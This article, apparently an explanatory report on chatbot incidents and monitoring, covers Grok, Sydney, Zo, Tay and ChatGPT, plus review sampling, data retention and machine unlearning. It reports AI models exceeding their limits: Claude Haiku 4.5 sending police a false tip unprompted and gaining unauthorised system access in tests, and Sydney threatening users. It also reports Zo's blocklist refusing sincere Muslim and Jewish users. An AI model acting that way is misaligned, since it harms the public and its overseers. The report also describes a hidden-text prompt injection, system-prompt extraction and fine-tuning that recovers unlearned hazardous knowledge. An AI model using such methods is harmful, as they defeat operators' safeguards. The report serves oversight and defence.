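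Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reads posts on X and replies publicly there when someone tags it. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about the killing of white farmers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes how Grok apologised when users complained, then returned to the subject.

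The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person or publish the altered prompt.

Futurism reported a purported system prompt that Grok had given to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. The prompt instructed Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect this even when the question was about something else. This fits what Grok did, but it is weak evidence because a chatbot can invent a system prompt.

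Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* pointed out that xAI's explanation lacked detail and that Musk often posted similar claims about South Africa, though that does not establish that he asked for the change. xAI had also blamed an employee in February, when users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek quotes an xAI engineer's statement that the employee had "pushed the change because they thought it would help". Whoever was responsible in May, xAI had not fixed the weakness that the February incident revealed.

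This time xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that no employee could change them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see part of what xAI asks of Grok. The Decoder noted that in April Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. Fine-tuning, which a published prompt doesn't reveal, could have caused this.

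### Sixteen hours in July

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code that prepared Grok's instructions. The company says the update restored old instructions by mistake. Staff noticed bad replies the following morning and began to investigate. The faulty instructions stayed in use for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

Engadget reprinted the three instructions that xAI blamed. They told Grok to be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, and to answer like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI concluded that Grok had put engaging the user above its other values and had echoed hateful posts.

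Czopek describes a thread that shows how this could happen. A troll account with a Jewish surname had mocked children who died in a flood in Texas. Grok replied with an antisemitic catchphrase about such surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, although it was responding to a hostile post and a leading question.

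xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. There are several reasons to doubt that this was the whole story:

- xAI had deliberately pushed Grok in the same direction days earlier. Over the 4 July weekend, it had added a line to the public prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI removed that line on 8 July.
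- The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanation "easily falsified", as Ha (2025) reported in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*. His reason was that Grok had started some of the hateful exchanges itself.
- Musk contradicted xAI on the day of its apology. In a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduced, he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

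Johnston's objection is strong against Musk's earlier claim that users had manipulated an overly obedient bot, but weaker against xAI's longer explanation, because an instruction to be offensive could lead Grok to start a hateful exchange. Musk's remark is a more serious problem for that explanation. xAI's experiments with the instructions may well show that Grok would not have posted these things without them, but they don't show that a model with different training would have responded to the same instructions by praising Hitler. Both the instructions and the model probably contributed.

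Afterwards, xAI published a revised prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI told Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume that both the media and posts on X are biased. This may make Grok echo posts less, but it makes Grok depend more on its training. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that covid vaccines had killed millions. If xAI trained Grok on such replies without checking them, Grok could repeat falsehoods from its training that it had been told to distrust when reading them in a thread.

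### Controls for training and reading

A delay between collecting conversations and training on them is useful only if someone inspects the data in the meantime. Meta's delay gave its researchers time to discover that a quarter of the conversations were hostile and that half of some kinds of complaint were doubtful. A delay would not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were users' real opinions and would have looked just as genuine a month later. In such cases, the developer needs to check what each signal rewards, for example by having trained raters compare the replies users liked most with those they liked least.

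Trust scores suit a chatbot that draws many trolls, and they work best when each user has given a fair amount of feedback. Someone who sends one message from each of ten accounts has no record to count against them. The scores can also penalise honest users who disagree with the model. If the checking model wrongly treats a dialect as offensive, people who speak it will seem to mislabel their own messages, and a filter that removes users entirely will discard everything they said. Before deleting anyone's feedback, the developer should have people from the affected groups read a sample of it.

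Every prompt change needs a second person's approval, and the software should refuse to run an unapproved prompt. A rule that relied on employees to follow the process failed at xAI in May. Preventing a fault like July's requires a further check, because that change was in code that selected the instructions, and a reviewer who looked only at the current prompt file could have missed it. The safest approach is to record the complete text that reaches the model, compare it with the approved version, and stop the release if they differ. The published prompt should also come from that record.

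Tests before an update should run the old and new versions on the same inputs. If an update raises the rate of hateful replies from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, then 3,000 test replies from each version would be enough to reveal the change, with about three hateful replies from the old version and 30 from the new one. For a chatbot that reads posts, the inputs have to include whole threads containing extremist posts, since a list of single questions would not have reproduced Grok's echoing of such posts. For a chatbot that trains on ratings, at least one measure must be independent of ratings, such as whether the chatbot corrects a user's plain mistake.

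Developers can also release an update to a few users first. If xAI had tried July's code on 1% of Grok's replies, 16 hours of exposure would have done about as much damage as ten minutes at full scale. Rare faults take longer to appear in such a trial, so a trial can't replace the tests.

The developer also needs a complete earlier version ready to run, including the model, prompt, surrounding code and classifiers. Restoring July's model would not have helped xAI if the faulty code had stayed in place. OpenAI sensibly made a quick change to the prompt, then did a full rollback. If a chatbot has long-term memory, the developer should also be able to delete notes saved during the faulty period, because the restored model will otherwise keep reading them.

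## Monitoring the outputs of a released chatbot

An operator that keeps an earlier version of its chatbot ready still has to know when to restore it. Grok's worst posts appeared publicly on X, where anyone could point them out, but most chatbot conversations are private, and often only the user sees a bad reply. Operators therefore combine several layers of monitoring, listed here in the order they usually act.

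| Layer | When it acts | What it catches late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | Before the user sees the reply | Kinds of harm missing from its training examples, and trouble that builds up over a long conversation |
| Automatic review of stored conversations | Minutes to months later | Everything it finds has already reached the user, and it can't find what nobody stored or searched |
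| User reports | When a user bothers to complain | Replies that the user liked, believed or provoked |
| Random samples read by people | Days or weeks later | Rare harm |
| Reports from journalists, researchers and other outsiders | Often weeks or months later | Harm in private conversations that nobody publishes |

### How much the layers catch

In 47% of the 227,637 public conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed, BlenderBot 3's safety classifier flagged more than 1% of the messages. Conversations averaged 23 messages, so a single flag was usually enough to exceed 1%. The flags cover users' messages as well as the bot's, so they don't measure how often the bot's messages were unsafe.

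The same classifier did much worse on real conversations than its test results suggested. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.80 and 0.94 on four older collections of unsafe messages, but 0.51 on the public conversations. After the team retrained it on labelled messages from the demo, it scored 0.98 on those conversations, though its score on one of the older collections fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The 0.51 somewhat exaggerates the weakness because BlenderBot 3 had already used this classifier to block replies, so the harmful replies left in the data were those it had missed.

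Checking replies one at a time can also miss a problem that develops slowly. OpenAI writes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation. It now uses safety summaries to help ChatGPT take earlier warning signs into account, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others.

Automatic review of stored conversations can use a slower model and consider the whole exchange, but someone has to choose which records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that left out relevant records. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of internal tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August it discovered more transcripts that should have been included, and these contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic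 then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four cases and no others as serious. Those records came from tests and training, but an operator could search public conversations in the same two stages.

User reports cost almost nothing, but they catch very few inappropriate messages. Paid workers agreed with about 1,230 of the complaints that BlenderBot 3's users made about such messages. Based on the sample the workers checked, the bot wrote an estimated 30,000 inappropriate messages, so users reported roughly 4% of them.

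Users flagged about 0.1% of the bot's messages in both adversarial and other conversations, even though the workers judged the bot inappropriate four times as often in the adversarial ones. An operator that relied on user reports would have concluded that the bot behaved equally well with hostile and friendly users.

Outsiders can test for faults that a company has overlooked. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that safeguards meant to warn parents failed to do so. User reports are unlikely to reveal this kind of fault, because parents who get no warning may not know that they should have received one.

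### Reviewing 10 million conversations a day

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would flag 900 of the harmful conversations and about 50,000 of the harmless ones. If people review all of the roughly 50,900 flagged conversations and each person reads 200 a day, the operator needs about 255 reviewers on duty every day, or roughly 360 employees working five days a week.

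Because harm is so rare, each reviewer would find only three or four harmful conversations a day. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.05% would cut the flags to 5,900 and the reviewers on duty to 30. Operators therefore often put a second, more careful classifier between the first one and the reviewers, although this means missing some of the 900 harmful conversations.

The 100 harmful conversations that the classifier missed are among 9.95 million unflagged ones. A random daily sample of 10,000 would contain none of them nine days out of ten. For a 95% chance of finding even one, people would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations, which would take 1,500 reviewers a day.

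A random sample in which reviewers find no bad replies is still useful for ruling out large failures. If a faulty update made one reply in 1,000 insulting and the classifier missed all of them, a random sample of 10,000 replies would contain about ten insulting ones.

### Sampling by risk

Most classifiers produce a score, so reviewers can find more missed cases by starting with the conversations just below the threshold. Suppose the 500,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores contain 80 of the 100 missed cases. If reviewers read 9,000 of these and 1,000 of the rest, they have a 76% chance of finding at least one case that day, compared with 10% for a random sample of the same size.

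However, they have to weight each harmful conversation they find rather than use the raw count as the rate, just as a team does when it labels documents for a data filter. A harmful conversation from the high-scoring group counts as 56 and one from the rest as about 9,400, so a single chance find among the rest would raise the estimate from around 100 missed cases to more than 9,000.

The main danger is that the classifier won't recognise a new kind of harm. Those conversations will then have low scores and end up in the group that reviewers hardly read. If reviewers read a thousand conversations from that group in a day and find none harmful, that is still consistent with as many as 28,000 harmful ones a day. After 30 such days, the limit falls to about 950 a day. The operator should therefore always keep part of the sample random, and choose the rest using several signals, such as user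 reports, topics and conversation length, instead of one classifier's score.

### Comparing an update with the old version

The number of conversations the classifier flags is a poor measure of whether an update has increased harm, because it hardly depends on how many conversations are harmful. If the harmful conversations in the example doubled to 2,000, the flags would rise from about 50,900 to 51,800, an increase of less than 2%. A school holiday could cause a similar increase by changing the mix of topics.

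A better comparison gives both versions to randomly chosen users at the same time and counts only the cases that reviewers confirm, without telling them which version wrote the reply. If each version gets 500,000 conversations, the old one should produce about 45 confirmed cases. When the two counts are *a* and *b*, a difference larger than about

2√(*a* + *b*)

is unlikely to be chance. If the new version has 70 cases, the difference is 25 and the limit is 21, so the operator should stop the release. With 60 cases, the difference of 15 is below the limit, and the trial has to continue. The formula treats every case as independent, so an operator should count a persistent user who causes ten of them only once.

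The comparison can still fail if the new version produces different kinds of harmful output. If harm doubles but the classifier catches 45% of it instead of 90%, the number of confirmed cases stays the same. Reviewers therefore also need to read some unflagged conversations from each version.

If the operator has also replaced the classifier, it has to run the new classifier on old conversations before comparing the rates. Without this step, comparing BlenderBot 3's rates before and after the retraining would mostly have measured the improvement in the classifier. Rescoring requires stored conversations, which is one reason companies want to keep them.

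### Counts from real use

Researchers outside the companies rely on open collections of conversations. For WildChat, Wenting Zhao and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they wrote. They collected a million conversations and ran two toxicity classifiers on them. At least one classifier flagged 10.5% of the users' messages and 6.6% of the chatbot's, while both flagged only 3.7% and 2.5%. Counting messages flagged by either classifier, rather than by both, thus more than doubles the measured rate. The rate may also depend on who the users were, since people who wanted free, anonymous access may well have behaved differently from ChatGPT's ordinary customers.

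OpenAI has much better data on its own users. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of ChatGPT's weekly users, then about 800 million, show signs of distress in a given week.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
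| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the numbers considerably. If its detector wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users who were not suicidal, those mistakes would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. Any cases the detector missed would have to be added to the total.

The table counts people in distress but doesn't measure how well ChatGPT answered them. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. The update went live on 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The Decoder reports that, in tests, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide, from 27% to 92% for psychosis, and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence.

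Outside clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement, with the new model giving 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o is an older model, this figure isn't directly comparable with the larger one. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a company can't treat any single grader's judgment, human or machine, as definitive. OpenAI also chose difficult cases for its tests, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of everyday conversations about suicide go wrong.

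In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce reported on over 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models respond much better when the crisis is obvious, but sometimes still respond poorly to stories and role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulated users more realistic by giving Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Simulation avoids exposing anyone's conversations, but it can't show how many real users are in each situation.

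### Who keeps and reads the conversations

In the worked example, staff read about 50,000 harmless conversations a day because of false alarms, or about 18 million a year. Many of these conversations are about illness, marriage or money, so a lower false positive rate protects privacy as well as reducing staff costs.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reads ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Sarah, one of the people in the article, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI had said in August 2025 that a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and may pass them to the police. At that time it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

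Companies keep conversations for very different lengths of time. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. Under terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training on them. Otherwise it erases deleted chats within 30 days, but it can keep rule-breaking conversations for two years.

A court can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025, the judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, even if users had asked for them to be deleted. The requirement to preserve new chats ended in late September.

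Removing names doesn't fully protect users' privacy. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024) studied WildChat and found identifying details in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests. They also found descriptions of sexual preferences and drug use, which software that detects names and phone numbers will not remove.

Anthropic's Clio tries to avoid the need for people to read individual conversations. Alex Tamkin and colleagues described how it works in a 2024 paper:

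1. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that include too few people or conversations.
5. Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before staff see them.

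In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the pattern of topics with 94% accuracy. On real conversations, it revealed that Anthropic's other safety classifiers had wrongly flagged, for example, people working on their own CVs and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing combat. Clio also found groups of accounts using Claude to produce spam.

The rule against small groups protects privacy but hides rare harm. If the 100 missed conversations in the worked example concerned 50 different subjects, each group would contain about two people and Clio would discard them all. Clio works best for finding common patterns that nobody thought to look for, and it can't replace a search for individual dangerous conversations.

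Critics object as much to companies storing chats as to companies reading them. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford (2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that some kept them indefinitely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants companies to resist bulk police demands for chats. Storing less is the surest protection, because a company can't hand over chats it has already erased.

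Another objection is that detection itself creates sensitive data. A flag that marks someone as possibly suicidal is new health information, which the user did not ask for and may never learn about. People who know that staff might read their words may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some who have nobody else to tell. Clio reduces the number of human readers, but a machine still processes each sampled conversation, and users have to trust the company to follow its own rules. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a company or government could misuse such a system for surveillance.

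These objections are strong against keeping every chat for years, but weaker against a classifier that stores a reply only if it finds a problem. An operator could delete most chats after 30 days, keep flagged ones until it has resolved the case, and ask volunteers to let it keep a small random sample of their chats for comparing versions. Volunteers won't represent all users perfectly, but the operator can limit the bias by comparing how often their chats are flagged with the rate for other users.

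### Time to detection

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a public website. It filled in the form as someone who might know something about the case. No user had asked it to do this. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running an internal test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out.

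The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic had taken 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

The harm was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. But the spam filter also removed the best chance of a complaint, and the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. No user was there to report it either, which left only the company's own records, where the evidence had been from the first day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action, and reports that the identified cases had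 minimal real-world impact.

An operator should record when each harmful output occurred, when somebody noticed it, when the operator stopped the cause, and when it told the people affected. Many legal duties to report an incident start only when a company learns of it. The Philadelphia delay would be nine days if counted from that moment, which would leave out the 72 days in which the monitoring failed.

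A fault also produces more harmful replies the longer it goes undetected. If it produces ten a day, finding it after 72 days instead of one allows about 710 more. Rare faults take longest to find. If users report 4% of harmful replies, as they did with BlenderBot 3, a fault that causes 25 a day will generate about one valid report a day, while one that causes a single harmful reply a week will take about half a year to generate its first report.

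The average time to detection will look too short if it includes only detected incidents, since those still hidden have no detection date. To correct for this, an operator can insert invented conversations with known faults into its stored records and time how long reviewers take to find them. If the operator deletes records after 30 days, any invented conversation not found by then should count as a miss. A real case like the one in Philadelphia would also be missed under that policy, since Anthropic found it after 72 days and could do so only because it still had the transcript.

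## What companies do after a harmful output

When a company notices a fault, it usually has to stop the harm before it understands the cause. Tay posted about 6,000 tweets an hour, so an hour of diagnosis with the bot still running would have meant 6,000 more. A sensible order of work is:

1. Contain the harm with whatever works fastest, and save copies of harmful posts before deleting them.
2. Keep the records. For each bad reply, engineers need the conversation, the model version, the full instructions, any text the chatbot fetched and the classifiers' scores. The company should also suspend routine deletion for these records.
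3. Find the part that caused the harm, by changing one part at a time.
4. Repair that part.
5. Test the repair on the inputs that caused the harm, on variants of them, and on ordinary questions that the repair may have spoiled. The test copy must have no connection to the public service. Microsoft put Tay back on Twitter by accident during testing.
6. Decide whether to reopen, against a standard set before the results came in, and start with a few users.
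7. Publish an account of what happened.

Keeping records can conflict with a promise to delete data, such as the one Scatter Lab made about its chatbot Lee Luda. The day before they sued the company, about 400 people asked a Seoul court to make it keep the database as evidence, according to The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021).

Engineers shouldn't rely on a chatbot's own explanation of a harmful output, because the chatbot can write a plausible incident report without any access to the facts. On the evening of 8 July 2025, Grok posted that its praise of Hitler was an error from "an earlier model iteration", as Czopek recounts. xAI later blamed a code update instead, in a statement that LatestLY (2025) reproduced.

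### Which repair fits which cause

| Repair | Time needed | What it fixes | What it only hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the service offline | Minutes | Nothing | Every cause, until the service returns |
| Rollback | Hours to a day | A fault that arrived with an update | A fault that the older version shares |
| New output filter | Hours to days | A missing or broken filter | Whatever leads the model to write the harmful text |
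| Changed prompt | Minutes | A bad instruction | Habits from training |
| Limits on use | Minutes to hours | Trouble that arises only beyond the limit | Trouble that also arises within it |
| Retraining | Days to months | Bad fine-tuning examples or reward signals | Habits from pretraining, if the developer only fine-tunes |
| Deleting data or the model | Minutes for stored text, months to replace a model | Private messages in a memory or reply database | What a surviving model has already learned from the data |

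Suppressing a harmful output with a filter or a system prompt instruction is fine as a temporary measure. To reduce GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI first changed the system prompt and then replaced the model. A company that doesn't go on to fix the cause will have problems, because users who look for the fault will find a way around the filter or instruction.

### Sydney

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and users soon discovered its internal code name, Sydney. Within days, it threatened people who had published its instructions and, in a two-hour conversation, insisted to *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that he did not love his wife and should be with the chatbot instead.

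In *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the chatbot's first week, Microsoft wrote that trouble appeared in chats of 15 or more questions. The company gave two reasons: a long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

Both explanations fit the way the system worked. For each reply, the model read the user's message, the recent conversation, the standing instructions and the top search results, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). The instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows. If the instructions run to 1,000 words and each exchange adds 250, the conversation makes up 56% of the two combined after five exchanges and 93% after 50, assuming the system keeps all of it. Much of the conversation is the model's own earlier replies, and a model trained to continue text will tend to follow one strange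 reply with another.

On 17 February, in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft capped chats at five exchanges per session and 50 per day. After five, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. The cap had little effect on most people, since the vast majority found their answers within five exchanges and only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Users who enjoyed long conversations were furious. Microsoft also changed the instructions so that the chatbot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and would not discuss sentience.

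The company then loosened the limits in steps:

| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per session | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| March, before the next increase | 15 | 150 |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The last two limits are above the 15 questions at which trouble had started, so by then Microsoft must have been relying on other fixes. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes one. The model had sometimes failed to distinguish between its own answers, the search results and the user's questions, so Microsoft added tags marking the source of each. The tags directly address the first of the two stated causes, while the cap only kept chats too short for that cause to matter.

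Microsoft could also retest after each change. Its staff wrote templates for conversations likely to turn harmful, and a second chatbot played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the results, using guidelines that the team had refined until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's. This method suits faults that build up over a conversation. Microsoft published no harm rates from these tests, so outsiders can't tell how much safer a 30-exchange chat was in June than in February.

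Long conversations are not the only cause of harmful outputs, and capping the number of exchanges does not prevent those triggered by web pages. When Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's instructions, asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his post and called him a threat. This did not require a two-hour session. A website later brought Sydney back by hiding instructions in text that the chatbot could read but users could not see.

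Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that it would not typically find such long and intricate chats in internal testing. That is a fair argument for a limited preview. But a November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum appears to describe a hostile Sydney during an earlier trial in India. If the post is genuine, Microsoft missed a warning more than two months before the launch. User ratings did not reveal the problem either, because 71% of users gave the AI-written answers a thumbs-up in the week when Sydney was making threats.

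### Zo

In December 2016, Microsoft replaced Tay with Zo, another chatbot that played a teenage girl, and programmed it to avoid politics and religion entirely.

In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft's chatbot Zo had called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message to a reporter, who had asked about healthcare. When the reporter sent only the name of Osama bin Laden, Zo offered an opinion on his capture. Microsoft replied that such answers were rare and that it had acted to prevent them. The company had built Zo's personality from public conversations and some private chats.

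A year later, Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* showed that the block shut out sincere users. Zo responded with sympathy to "I get bullied sometimes" and asked what had happened, but when the message was "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a remark that a song had played at the user's bar mitzvah, but readily chatted about going to church on Sunday. If the user persisted with a blocked topic, Zo left the conversation.

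Microsoft never explained how the block worked, but these failures are what one would expect from checking the user's message against a list of words. A question about healthcare contains no listed word, so the chatbot answers and can bring up the Quran unprompted. A teenager who mentions her hijab triggers the block whatever she means. Even if one in 50 people who mention Islam to such a bot were trying to bait it, the block would turn away 49 others for each troll. The two reports are a year apart, so Microsoft may have extended the list in between, which would have prevented some of the unprompted remarks but blocked more harmless messages.

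The words Microsoft chose to restrict in Zo, Tay's successor, matched the abuse aimed at Tay. The restrictions made Zo less likely to repeat Tay's most embarrassing posts, but also led it to treat Jewish and Muslim users worse than Christian users. After Quartz asked Microsoft about this, Zo became a little less abrupt about some terms. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

Other developers have also blocked sensitive queries to avoid harmful output. Vice reported that Meta's Galactica returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", although it generated fake scientific papers on many other subjects.

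Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, restricted how users could change its bots. A bot could remember what a user taught it during their conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve the material before the bot repeated it to other users. The company's chief executive told Quartz that organised trolls had tried several times to corrupt its best-known bot and failed. This approach lets users discuss subjects such as religion, but it doesn't address prejudice already in the training data, which is the likelier source of Zo's remark about the Quran.

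### Removing what a model has learned

A company can delete a message from a reply database with one command, but removing its effect on a trained model is much harder because no single parameter holds the message. Each training step slightly adjusts a huge number of parameters, and every later step starts from the adjusted values. A fact in the message may also appear in thousands of other documents, so a model trained without the message might still output that fact.

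The only certain way to remove data from a trained model is to train it again from scratch without that data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to do this with less computation. The developer splits the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To delete one person's record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This saves less computation as requests accumulate, since ten requests that fall at random will affect about 40% of the parts, and 60 will affect about 95%. The method also suits chatbots poorly, because 20 models each trained on a twentieth of the web would write much worse than one model trained on all of it.

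Most current methods therefore change the finished model. In a simple version, the developer trains it to minimise

error on text to keep − *λ* × error on text to forget,

where *λ* sets how strongly to push. If *λ* is too small, the model still knows the material, and if it is too large, the model loses neighbouring knowledge or starts writing nonsense. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity when it reads about the unwanted subject. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues used one of these on a model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on WMDP-Bio, the quiz on knowledge related to biological weapons, fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its general knowledge score fell by only one point.

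Later attacks suggest that "unlearned" models keep most of the knowledge they seem to have forgotten. Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous ability from such models by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger "unlearned" a set of facts, retaught the model some of them, and found that it regained 88% of its original accuracy on the others. It could not have recovered those from different facts if it had really lost them. Storing a model's parameters at lower precision, which many people do to save memory, can also undo unlearning. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average before this compression and 83% after it.

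A more robust approach is to apply unlearning to the model first, then train a partly reset copy to imitate the result. Bruce Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that this resisted relearning about as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. They worked with small models, and for a large chatbot even 60% of a full training run is very expensive for removing one person's details.

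Unlearning combined with an output filter may be enough protection if the operator keeps the model's weights private, because users then can't fine-tune the model to recover what was removed. It isn't enough for a model with open weights, and copies downloaded before the unlearning still contain the removed material.

Using only a filter is a cruder response. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely said went to prison for bribery. The filter blocked the false claim, but it also blocked all true statements about anyone with that name.

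### Seven incidents compared

The times in the table run from the launch, or from the faulty update, to the company's first effective action.

| Chatbot | Time to action | Repair | Stated cause | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 16 hours | Taken offline, later replaced by Zo | A coordinated attack on an unnamed weakness | No |
| Lee Luda | 20 days | Taken offline, database and model to be destroyed | For the leaked names, an automatic filter that had missed them | Yes, by the regulator |
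| BlenderBot 3 | Stayed online, with a statement after 3 days | Retrained on users' feedback the next year | Conversational models sometimes imitate unsafe language | Largely |
| Galactica | 2 days | Demo closed, weights left available | None given | There was nothing to check |
| Sydney | 10 days | Limits on length, new instructions, tags | Long chats and copied tone | Partly |
| GPT-4o | 3 days to a new prompt, 5 to full rollback | Earlier model restored | Several changes that together weakened the main reward signal | No |
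| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Bot disabled, code removed, prompt rewritten | Old instructions restored by mistake | Partly |

OpenAI's explanation of the flattery incident is the fullest here. OpenAI first published a short post that Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", then a second that he likened to a good postmortem of a service outage. In the second post, OpenAI gave a timeline, described its release tests, and admitted that it had overruled some of its testers. It also admitted that it had failed to announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. But the explanation is one of the hardest to check, because OpenAI kept the faulty model, the reward signals and the test results private.

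Meta gave little explanation for BlenderBot 3's harmful outputs but plenty of evidence. Shuster and colleagues report that Meta's statement gave rates for each kind of complaint, including 1.36% of messages flagged as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. Xu and colleagues later released over 353,000 conversations, so anyone could check Meta's figures.

Korea's privacy regulator opened an investigation into Scatter Lab's chatbot Lee Luda on 12 January 2021, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The regulator disproved the company's claim that it had anonymised its training data, which outsiders without legal powers could not have done by talking to the chatbot.

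Taken together, the seven cases suggest what a useful public account should contain:

- when the fault began, when somebody noticed it and when it stopped
- how many people received harmful replies, and how the company estimated this
- which part failed, with the exact wording if that part was text, as xAI gave for Grok's instructions
- what happened when engineers changed that part and nothing else
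- which warnings the company had before the launch, and why it went ahead
- how the repaired version did on the same tests, including any new refusals
- something that outsiders can examine, such as a prompt, a sample of replies or an independent auditor's report

Companies report the fourth item least often. xAI mentioned experiments but gave no figures, and OpenAI did not report what happened when it left out only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. Without a test that isolates the suspected cause, a company's explanation is a plausible guess.

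A company can reasonably withhold details that would help attackers while a fault is still open, and security teams publish them after the repair. This doesn't justify permanent silence about Tay. Microsoft's apology, which Ethics Unwrapped quotes, listed the filtering, user studies and stress tests done before the launch but never identified the weakness they missed, so other developers could learn little from the apology.

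### Duties to report

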